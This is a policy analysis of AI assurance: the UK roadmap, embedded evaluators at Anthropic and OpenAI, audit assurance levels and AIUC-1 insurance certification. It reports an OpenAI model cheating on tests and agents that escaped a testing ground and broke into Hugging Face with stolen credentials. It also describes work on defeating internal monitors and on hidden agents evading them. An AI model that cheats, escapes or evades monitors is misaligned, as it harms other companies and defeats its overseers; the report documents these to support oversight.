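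BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, supported professionalisation and had called for a register. DSIT suggested starting with auditors, because auditing is more mature than other kinds of assurance. But it considered a regulated professional body premature and asked for a voluntary code of ethics first.

This was a cautious choice, and it does address the shortage of skills. But the government's objection to certifying methods also applies to certifying people, because an examiner cannot test whether candidates follow best practice until somebody has agreed what it is. A buyer who hires a registered auditor knows that the auditor has suitable training and has promised to behave well, but not how often the auditor's tests pass a bad system. The value of a certificate depends heavily on that error rate. The roadmap does not cover certification of the AI products themselves.

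In ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025), Esther Mallowah of the accountants' institute points out that assessors can apply ISAE 3000, an existing general standard for assurance work, to AI. She adds that people still disagree about whether it is sufficient.

### What the government had delivered by late 2026

In the roadmap, the government promised a consortium to build the profession, a framework of the skills assessors need, a map of the information they need from clients, and an £11 million innovation fund.

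The consortium started work on 8 June 2026, nine months after the roadmap came out. BCS leads it, and the other members include UKAS, the British Standards Institution, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute. BCS has an interest in the result because it offers its own memberships and certificates. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists what the consortium should produce in its first year, including the code of ethics with a process for registration, the skills framework and the information requirements.

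In September, techUK's *One year on* (2026), the programme for a conference about the roadmap, described work on all of these as under way. At the end of November, *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* (Buckley, 2026), a summary of a techUK paper, described the whole roadmap in much the same words. The consortium is not late, since it has until about June 2027. But two years after the government first described the market's problems, a hospital still could not use the planned register to find an AI auditor.

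DSIT had said the fund would open for applications in spring 2026, but on 7 January it announced a contract worth £10.5 million before tax for the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national institute for the science of measurement. According to DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), the official award notice, NPL will run a new centre from April 2026 to March 2030. It will develop tests for AI systems, study how to measure their performance, and help companies validate assurance products. DSIT held no competition, saying that technical reasons left no reasonable alternative supplier.

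ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* describes the centre as part of the £11 million fund. If the whole contract is paid from the fund, it uses 95% of the money and leaves about £500,000. DSIT spent a similar amount on an earlier competition, which paid four teams to develop ways of auditing AI for bias. The September conference programme still referred to the fund "as it opens for applications", which suggests the spring round had not happened. Start-ups may benefit in other ways, since NPL says the centre will offer expertise and support to companies that want to develop and pilot assurance tools.

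Paying for measurement research is a sensible use of public money. A better way to test AI helps every assessor, so a single firm that paid to develop one would subsidise its competitors. DSIT calls the market incentives for such investment "currently weak". The uneven test results for Google's probe also showed that the research is needed. In *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*, Crick (2026) writes that users need to know the conditions of a test, the uncertainty in its results and how far they apply elsewhere. The centre was still asking the public for evidence until 9 October 2026 to help it decide which testing problems to address first.

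In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, decided to abolish DSIT, the programme's sponsor. Penketh's *All change in government departments for the tech sector* reports that Kanishka Narayan, the minister who had launched the consortium, would now attend cabinet as minister for AI. That could help the programme. The Institute for Government, a think tank, called the reorganisation a mistake because three departments with wider responsibilities would have to work out who did what.

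### Has anyone started buying?

DSIT's earlier report proposed to increase demand with a website where companies could find assurance tools and guidance, and a free self-assessment called AI Management Essentials, which DSIT hoped to build into government purchasing. Neither is among the roadmap's four actions, which mostly help suppliers and don't require anyone to buy assurance.

In 2024 the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, published a briefing that proposed stronger measures. It recommended a three-year path to compulsory assurance standards, which could create thousands of customers for inventors. It also recommended spending £50 million, more than four times the size of the innovation fund, on "pull mechanisms" such as prizes that the government pays only when a technology reaches a set goal. A prize of this kind gives an inventor at least one certain customer.

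The trade association techUK says in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) that demand is already "real and growing". It reports that investors ask for assurance evidence before they commit money, that insurers consider it when deciding on cover, and that purchasing teams are starting to write AI governance into contracts. These claims are plausible, but techUK gives no figures for them, and its members include companies that sell assurance. Meanwhile, some insurers have been excluding AI from their policies altogether.

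Sales figures would show whether the market is growing, but in September 2026 techUK was still quoting the £1.01 billion estimate for 2024. The clearest sign of growth is the rise in the government's count of specialist firms, from 17 in a 2023 study to 84 in the 2024 report, but that report came out ten months before the roadmap.

Most operators of energy, water and transport systems buy their AI from someone else, so they could insist on evidence before signing a contract. But in the techUK paper on critical infrastructure, Buckley writes that these organisations still need to decide who is responsible for AI risk. If nobody at a water company is responsible for it, nobody there has much reason to pay for an audit. Buckley also writes that buyers need to be taught enough to understand the technology, and asks the government to map where these operators use AI.

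Buckley also suggests that suppliers reuse assurance evidence to reduce costs. Suppose an independent assessment costs £50,000. Twenty water companies that each commissioned one would spend £1 million in total. If the supplier commissioned one assessment and shared it with all twenty, the cost would be £2,500 per customer, plus whatever each company spent checking that the results applied to its own equipment. The supplier will pay for that assessment only if it expects customers to ask for it, so Buckley wants regulators to publish shared expectations.

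For severe risks, the most important customers are the few companies that build the most powerful models. In 2024 the government said it would introduce binding requirements for these companies. But *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says that the AI Security Institute still has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill.

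So far, the only new buyer the programme has clearly produced is the government itself, which is paying NPL for research. It could create others by refusing to buy AI for sensitive work unless the supplier provides an independent assessment. Suppliers that wanted those contracts would have to hire assessors, and could show the same evidence to private customers. The rule would need to define an acceptable assessment, and the consortium's work could help with that.

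## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Britain's AI Security Institute and private evaluators depend on developers' goodwill for access to models. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI went further than before and agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. There, evaluators can read internal records and question staff, and so learn things that no test of a finished product would show. The developer still decides whom to admit and what to show them, and has some control over what they publish.

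### From product tests to internal reviews

OpenAI says it has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since the launch of GPT-4 in 2023. One of its regular testers is METR, a non-profit that measures what advanced models can do on their own. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had given outside assessors of o3, a model released in April 2025, both early checkpoints (snapshots of the model during development) and the final candidates for launch.

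TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported that METR had little time to test OpenAI's o3 and expected the model could score higher with more effort from the testers. METR also found that o3 tended to cheat on tests, and warned that testing a model's abilities before release was not enough to manage the risks.

A rushed test can show that a model can do something dangerous, but a rushed test that finds nothing is weak evidence that the model can't. Testing just before a launch also comes too late for some dangers. A developer may use a new model to write its own code for months before selling it, and any sabotage by the model in that period would happen before the testers arrived.

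Over the following year, METR obtained broader access. In October 2025 it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, drawing on unredacted internal documents, written answers from Anthropic and interviews with key employees. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating developer shared its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). METR could disclose only the non-public information that the developers approved. Developers could also withdraw without any announcement, so readers couldn't tell whether a company with bad results had dropped out.

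METR staff also began testing developers' internal safeguards. In March 2026, one of them spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. METR reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had since done the same at OpenAI, with similar results.

METR worked closely with Anthropic but still criticised it. In a review published in May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey provided little information about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

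### Promises after a break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its agents had escaped from a testing ground. The agents had used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get information for a task. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

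In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on every leading AI company to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not the others did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on 12 September. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

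Customers played little part in these events. OpenAI had an embarrassing incident to explain, the public was alarmed, and refusing to match a rival's promise would have made OpenAI look bad. The incident also harmed an outside company, Hugging Face, so OpenAI's customers had little reason of their own to ask for an investigation.

### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving METR employee-like access. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They have about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

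METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic says it cannot veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in categories agreed in advance, but it decides whether a passage belongs in one of them. If "training methods" were a category, for example, Anthropic would decide whether a sentence about a fault in its training revealed a method.

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison overstates METR's independence, because a bank cannot remove its examiners. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff and Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules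 for accountants would disqualify METR staff with such ties from auditing Anthropic.

METR has published findings that Anthropic would not have welcomed, which is some defence against the charge that it is too close to the company. It has no similar defence against the charge that it lacks authority. If Anthropic ended the arrangement after a harsh report, METR could tell the public but couldn't demand that its access be restored.

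Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a non-profit that specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. It was in early talks with Hugging Face. These evaluators get less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

### What METR found, and what it could print

METR used its access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If AI systems do more of the work of building their successors, AI abilities could grow faster than anyone can test them. Outsiders without such access can measure the models a company releases, but they can't see how much of the research its AI did.

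In a result that appeared on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on AECI, an index of benchmark results, had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thought AI had probably caused much of the acceleration but had no decisive evidence.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers therefore could not check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers.

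That is a respectable reason, since a detailed account of how Anthropic accelerates its research could help competitors do the same, which might increase the risk METR was studying. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and readers can't tell how much of the missing text served each purpose. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently if they had been able to see it.

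METR had the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can see from the table where the gaps are and lower their confidence accordingly, which they could not do if the report looked complete.

A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), compares a private version of Anthropic's August risk report with other internal data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for this kind of risk. A warning threshold is of little use if the company that set it can cross it without noticing, and an evaluator who saw only the public report would have had a much weaker basis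 for raising the problem.

### Four pilots at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR, the start-ups Apollo Research and Goodfire, and Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that studies how AI models behave. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information and to delay publication.

Apollo has the most clearly defined job. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that a team of six would spend four months looking for signs that OpenAI's models try to subvert the controls on them. OpenAI's announcement, as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists four claims for the team to assess:

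- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests do not provoke it.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redaction affects its conclusions. The rule is stricter for what employees tell Apollo in conversation, which Apollo can publish only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer said that a monitor had been switched off for a week, Apollo might establish this from the monitor's logs. Apollo may also report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

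METR's role is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run. METR and OpenAI also plan another assessment of OpenAI's monitors.

Goodfire will examine the internals of models during training. OpenAI says this work is mainly for its own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire a few months earlier, which would make Goodfire an awkward choice for a job that depended on its independence.

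Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff have six weeks from early December to review the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (when a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly). They can ask for more access during the pilot, and will publish which requests OpenAI approved or declined. If they disagree with OpenAI about access or redactions, they can appeal to its executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee also receives the unredacted findings.

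| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training records and monitoring data | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it within agreed categories | OpenAI can request it for confidential information | OpenAI can request it for non-public information |
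| Other limits on publishing | No veto for Anthropic | Staff remarks need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | No results on models that only OpenAI uses |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limit. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, and outsiders often know least about a developer's newest models. If Transluce found that an unreleased model lied to its testers, it could tell OpenAI's board committee but not the public.

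Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Other researchers made the same complaint about the whole programme. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, where staff discuss their work. Apollo's team may speak freely only with people OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive.

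OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce plans a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, though the details are not final. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for voluntarily choosing capable partners, but considers the programme a retreat from Altman's pledge.

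By early December Apollo was complaining too. Alex Meinke, its head of research, said OpenAI had treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Three of Apollo's four claims concern other things, such as what models do during internal use, so this restriction could leave the team unable to answer most of its own questions. Apollo could complain publicly because it had insisted on the right to describe its working conditions.

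### Three dismissals

An evaluator inside a company learns a great deal from employees who volunteer information. Von Arx says these employees help evaluators find their blind spots. In October, news that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, raised the question of whether employees there will volunteer information.

The Wall Street Journal first reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed the three researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). A week later, the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups denying that they had mishandled sensitive information. They wrote that the way OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work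 as they used to.

Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he was given no further details. According to the letter, Balesni was working with other companies to make sure AI systems can still be monitored, and had taken care to remove sensitive details from what he shared. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

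OpenAI says that an investigation found the researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. It called the matter a significant breach of trust but did not say publicly what they had shared.

Outsiders can't settle this without the evidence from the investigation. Both accounts could be partly true, since a researcher whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still pass on something the rules forbid. A company needs such rules if it lets evaluators near its most sensitive systems. But employees who don't know where Korbak went wrong can't be sure which conversations are safe, so the cautious response is to tell evaluators as little as possible. OpenAI could reduce that fear by publishing a clear rule on what staff may tell an embedded evaluator and protecting anyone who follows it.

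### How much an audit can establish

Brundage, a former policy adviser at OpenAI, leads AVERI, a non-profit institute that promotes outside audits of leading AI developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Without such a scale, a company could call both a week of product testing and a year of investigation an "independent audit".

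| Level | How the auditors work | What they can detect | What they can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A time-limited check of particular systems, relying heavily on what the company provides | Faults in the systems they test | Problems elsewhere in the company, and anything it leaves out | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, and a view of the whole company | Gaps between its claims, its systems and its decisions | Subtle errors and careful deception | $1 million or more |
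| AAL-3 | Direct checks of many more claims | Subtler errors and some deception | The best-concealed deception | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checks designed to withstand deception | Any deception large enough to matter | Dangers that nobody yet knows how to test for | Several million dollars a year |

Suppose a developer claims that a monitor checks everything its internal agents do, but one team has been running its agents without the monitor. At AAL-1, auditors could attack a copy of the monitor and count how many planted offences it missed, but they would not find out about that team. At AAL-2, they could interview the team and compare its records with the company's policy, but forged records might fool them. At AAL-3, they would look for the agents' activity in the underlying computer logs. At AAL-4, they would need a way to account for all the company's computing,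 so that a hidden group of agents would show up as missing capacity.

Higher levels matter most to a reader who suspects concealment. Suppose one developer in ten hides a serious problem and an audit catches a fifth of those that do. After a clean result, the chance that a developer is hiding nothing rises only from 90% to about 92%. If the audit catches four-fifths of them, it rises to about 98%. These catch rates are invented, but the same calculation applies to any certificate.

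Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all leading developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They say AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and call for research and trials to change that.

They also want auditors to choose their own measures instead of confirming the ones a company prefers, and to attach conditions to their conclusions. For example, a finding about a monitor should lapse if the developer replaces the model behind it. Many of them work for organisations that would carry out audits or use the results, including METR, Apollo, Transluce and the AI Underwriting Company, so they have a stake in more auditing, but they also know from experience what evaluators can't see.

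The paper came out months before the arrangements of late 2026, and the grades here are the writer's own. The brief testing of o3 before its release was AAL-1 at best. METR's work at Anthropic comes closest to AAL-2, because METR's staff can see much of what the company's own risk assessors see and have checked a company report against internal data. It falls short of a full AAL-2 audit because the November assessment covered one kind of risk, while the paper requires a view of the whole company.

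Transluce's pilot belongs at AAL-1, since it covers selected tests on a few models for six weeks. METR's work at OpenAI, with deep access to a single training run, is also nearer to AAL-1. Apollo's plan was closer to AAL-2 because it included training, testing and internal use, but if OpenAI has narrowed it as much as Meinke says, it will be another AAL-1 audit. Goodfire's work doesn't fit on the scale because it helps a developer's researchers fix their models rather than checking the developer's claims.

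None of these arrangements could rule out deliberate deception. OpenAI chooses which records its assessors see, and even METR's staff at Anthropic use systems that Anthropic runs.

### Who would pay for the answers

Brundage and colleagues expect much of the demand to come from organisations that use AI. A bank and a government agency could both rely on the same audit of a model instead of each trying to examine it. This would most help buyers without AI safety experts of their own. The audit could also protect the buyer in court. The law has not settled what counts as reasonable care, but if a model caused harm, the bank could show that it had followed a recognised, independent assessment when it chose the model.

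Suppliers that build on someone else's model have a related reason to want audits. A company that sells a medical assistant based on Claude can have its own software checked, but according to the paper, that check is fully credible only if someone has also audited Claude.

An audit makes investors less likely to fund a developer with a hidden problem, and the paper predicts that insurers will want the evidence too. Developers that pass could raise money more cheaply and win more contracts. The paper urges governments to require audits in their purchasing rules, with the strictest requirements for fields such as health and defence. The US defence department's dispute with Anthropic is a reason for caution about this proposal, because the department used its purchasing power to remove limits on AI.

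According to the paper, market pressure fails when buyers cannot tell which developers are careful, the same problem that drives good used cars out of the market in Akerlof's model. Audits could correct this by showing buyers the difference.

Audits would not correct the problem if only some developers took part. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that audits will always cost something, so a developer that volunteers may put itself at a disadvantage, while the public remains exposed to the companies that refuse, which may have the most to hide. Customers could punish those companies by buying elsewhere, but only if they cared more about audit results than about price and performance.

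The fee is unlikely to deter the largest developers. A $1 million audit would be 0.02% of revenue for a company with $5 billion a year. The bigger concerns are the time of senior staff, the risk of leaking a valuable method, and the publicity if the auditors find something bad. These concerns grow with the level of assurance, and OpenAI's restrictions suggest that it takes them seriously.

So far, little of the money has come from the customers the paper describes. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. METR says developers have given it access and tokens, meaning free use of their models. In August 2026 it reported funding commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months. With this kind of funding, evaluators don't have to depend on fees from the company they examine, but their work also doesn't show what a buyer would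 pay.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced the largest sums. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Their combined investment of at least $400 million a year would pay for several hundred AAL-2 audits, far more than the handful of leading developers could use. The money is for building capacity, and some of it may fund testing for Accenture's ordinary clients. Accenture's business is helping organisations adopt AI, so it has the staff to do the work and a commercial reason to reassure those organisations.

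Business customers may well pay for evidence that a model is reliable for their own work. They have much less reason to pay for what METR studied at Anthropic. A bank can use Claude without knowing how quickly Anthropic's research is accelerating, although the answer could matter a great deal to people who never use Claude. This evidence benefits the public, so it is natural for governments to fund or require it. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

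## AIUC-1: a private standard tied to insurance

An insurer pays when its customers' AI systems fail, so it has a reason to find out how safe they are. It can estimate the risk, specify safeguards that would reduce it, and lower the premium after checking that the customer uses them. Boiler insurers worked this way in the nineteenth century. The AI Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, wants to do the same for AI agents. Its standard, AIUC-1, sets out the safeguards an agent needs to qualify for cover.

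### How a lower premium can pay for a safeguard

Suppose a retailer's customer-service agent has a 4% chance each year of making a mistake that costs the retailer $2 million. The expected loss is $80,000 a year. An insurer adds 50% for expenses and profit and charges $120,000. A monitor would cut the chance of the mistake to 1.5%, which lowers the premium to $45,000. If the monitor costs $30,000 a year and an outside check that it works costs $10,000, the retailer spends $40,000 to save $75,000.

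In general, a safeguard pays for itself through the premium if

(1 + m)(p₀ − p₁)L > s + a

where m is the insurer's markup, p₀ and p₁ are the chances of a loss without and with the safeguard, L is the size of the loss, s is the cost of the safeguard and a is the cost of checking it. Without the check, the insurer could not tell careful retailers from careless ones. It would charge them all the same, and the monitor would earn no discount.

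Even an uninsured retailer would gain from this monitor, which costs $30,000 and prevents $50,000 of expected losses. But the retailer probably doesn't know that the chances are 4% and 1.5%. An insurer with hundreds of similar customers can learn them from claims. Its discount also gives the retailer a certain saving this year instead of a possible one later.

Insurance can also make companies less careful, because the insurer pays for their mistakes. Insurers limit this problem, known as moral hazard, by making customers pay the first part of any loss and by refusing claims from customers who switched off a required safeguard.

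### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors including Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann (Fortune, 2025). Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, used to work at Anthropic. By September 2026 it had raised $40 million, according to *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026).

The standard has 51 requirements, which AIUC divides into 130 controls. Half of the controls are mandatory, and whether the others apply depends on what the agent does. The table gives examples from each of the six areas, as Limebear describes them in *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, a guide from the voice-AI company ElevenLabs.

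| Area | Examples of what AIUC-1 requires |
|---|---|
| Data and privacy | Limits on the data an agent can reach, and safeguards against showing one customer's data to another |
| Security | Outside tests of resistance to attack, and controls on who can use the agent |
| Safety | Tests before launch, and human review of high-risk answers |
| Reliability | Safeguards against invented answers and unsafe use of other software, with outside tests of both |
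| Accountability | Plans for three kinds of AI failure, activity logs, and telling people when they are talking to an AI |
| Society | Guardrails against use in cyberattacks and against catastrophic misuse |

A company that wants a certificate first chooses which agent to submit. AIUC compares the agent with the requirements and helps the company fill any gaps. It then tests the working product with attacks based on real incidents, such as messages that try to trick the agent into revealing private data. Finally, an outside auditor reviews the evidence and judges whether the agent meets the standard. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1* (2026) says this takes most organisations four to eight weeks.

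The certificate lasts a year. AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter and can also revise the standard each quarter as new kinds of attack appear. This schedule is sensible because agents change quickly, but an agent's maker could still replace the underlying model the day after a test and sell the new version for almost three months before the next test.

Schellman, an American compliance firm, was the first auditor that AIUC accredited. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* has since offered audits of a company's policies and controls, and Sensiba, an accounting and advisory firm, has gained provisional accreditation. In October 2026 AIUC and the much better-known AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, created a joint review of the business risks of AI systems (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The review combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2,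 the AICPA's widely used examination of how a company protects data, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). Many software buyers already ask for a SOC 2 report, so the partnership could put AIUC-1 in front of customers who have never heard of it.

### The ElevenLabs policy

In February 2026 ElevenLabs announced that it was the first company with an insurance policy based on AIUC-1. Businesses use its agents to answer customers' calls, book appointments and make sales, and the company says more than three million of them are in use.

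The agents went through 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories. ElevenLabs says the results confirmed that the agents were robust, but does not say how many tests they failed. If they passed every one, their failure rate on tests of the same kind would be below about one in 1,950, with 95% confidence. For a single category, if the tests were spread evenly, the same calculation would only show a rate below about one in 140. Failures on ordinary calls should be rarer, because most callers aren't trying to trick the agent, but an insurer would have to guess how much rarer.

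The policy covers financial losses from an agent's invented answers, data leaks and unauthorized advice, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with Kvist. AIUC's customers buy cover for the three to five risks that worry them most. AIUC's test results inform the policy, but traditional insurers hold the risk, so they would pay most or all of a claim.

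ElevenLabs has not published the policy's premium, limit or exclusions, and it names the insurers only as "leading insurers". The notes to *AIUC-1*, a podcast episode with AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani, mention Lloyd's of London, but Lloyd's is a marketplace of many insurers. AIUC advertised policies covering up to $50 million in losses when it launched, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*, but ElevenLabs may have bought far less. According to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, separate AI liability policies from other suppliers have limits of $2 million to $50 million and cost from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars a year.

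The premium is secret, so nobody outside the deal can tell whether ElevenLabs' safeguards earned it a discount, as the retailer's monitor did in the example. The case does show that insurers will accept an AIUC-1 certificate as a condition of cover, which already gives a company that wants cover some reason to install the safeguards.

Kvist thinks companies want AIUC-1 because it helps them sell AI agents. A risk manager at a large bank has to approve or reject an AI agent with little information about how often such agents fail. In Kvist's view, a third party that has tested many companies' agents can judge the risk of failure better than any one bank's security chief.

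ElevenLabs' customers can also get their own agents certified, and they start with up to 75% of the requirements met because ElevenLabs built the safeguards into its platform. Immobiliare.it, Italy's largest property website, took four weeks to get an agent that answers questions about homes certified, and its engineers spent less than two hours setting up the tests. The standard therefore gave ElevenLabs a reason to do the awkward engineering once for all its customers, which is much of an applied builder's job.

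Other companies have since announced certificates. Fieldguide (2026), which makes AI software for auditors, announced its certificate in May. KPMG (2026) followed in August, after more than 900 tests of an agent called aIQ Capture. It said that Fin (AI for customer service), Harvey (legal work), Cursor (coding) and Lovable (building apps) were also certified. None of these companies is a leading developer of general-purpose models.

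In its announcement, KPMG presents the certificate to clients as proof that it follows its own advice, and does not mention buying insurance. For a company like this, AIUC-1 works mainly as a quality mark, and the company has to recover the cost of the safeguards through sales and fewer accidents.

### Other insurers are excluding AI

While AIUC was preparing its first policies, some of the largest American insurers were asking regulators for permission to exclude AI-related risks from theirs. They included AIG, Great American and WR Berkley, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. PYMNTS also lists Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers, and reports that state regulators approved more than 80% of the requests.

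Many insurers use standard exclusions written by ISO, part of the data company Verisk. ISO's forms underlie about 82% of American property and casualty policies, by one estimate that PYMNTS cites. In January 2026 Verisk introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The first and broadest removes cover for injuries, property damage and harms such as libel. The second removes cover only for libel and similar harms. The third removes cover for injuries and damage from a company's products and completed work. If a hardware shop's chatbot told a customer to mix two cleaning products and the resulting gas poisoned the customer, the shop would lose its cover for the injury under the first exclusion but keep it under the second.

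These forms define generative AI broadly. The definition quoted in Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* covers any system that learned from data and can create "content or responses". Berkley's own exclusion goes further, applying to policies that protect directors and professionals and excluding even claims that arise because a company failed to notice that someone else's material came from AI.

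By mid-2026, nobody knew how many insurers were using the Verisk forms. Insurance lawyer Alana McMullin expected rapid adoption but said insurers might hesitate because broad exclusions make a policy less attractive to companies that now use AI everywhere (*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, Insurance Journal, 2026).

Most cyber insurers still cover losses involving AI. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that insurers reviewed their policies after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents had escaped from tests and attacked other companies, but that most clarified the wording instead of adding exclusions. A gap remains when there is no hacker. Claims usually require that somebody got in without permission, which may not be the case if a company lets an agent into its network to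 fix weaknesses and the agent exposes private files.

Exclusions could increase demand for safeguards. Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, reports an estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may sit in ordinary policies not designed for them. A company with such a policy has free cover for its agent, and its premium stays the same whether or not it installs a monitor. An exclusion would remove that cover and might lead the company to a specialist insurer with stricter requirements. The estimate comes from *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a study led by AIUC, which gains if companies decide that their ordinary policies are inadequate. However, researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI co-wrote the study, along with people from insurers and universities.

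Cyber insurance developed in much the same way. Companies successfully claimed for cyberattacks under ordinary policies, so insurers excluded the attacks and sold cover for them separately. But a company that loses its AI cover may not replace it. PYMNTS cites a warning that small and medium-sized firms are the most exposed because they often lack specialist policies.

The largest AI developers have had trouble buying enough insurance. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy said the amount was much lower. $300 million is a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay that year to settle one copyright case with authors ($1.5 billion). Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests for exclusions, and to require leading developers that sell to the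 state to carry explicit AI cover. Developers could meet that requirement only if insurers were willing to sell them the cover.

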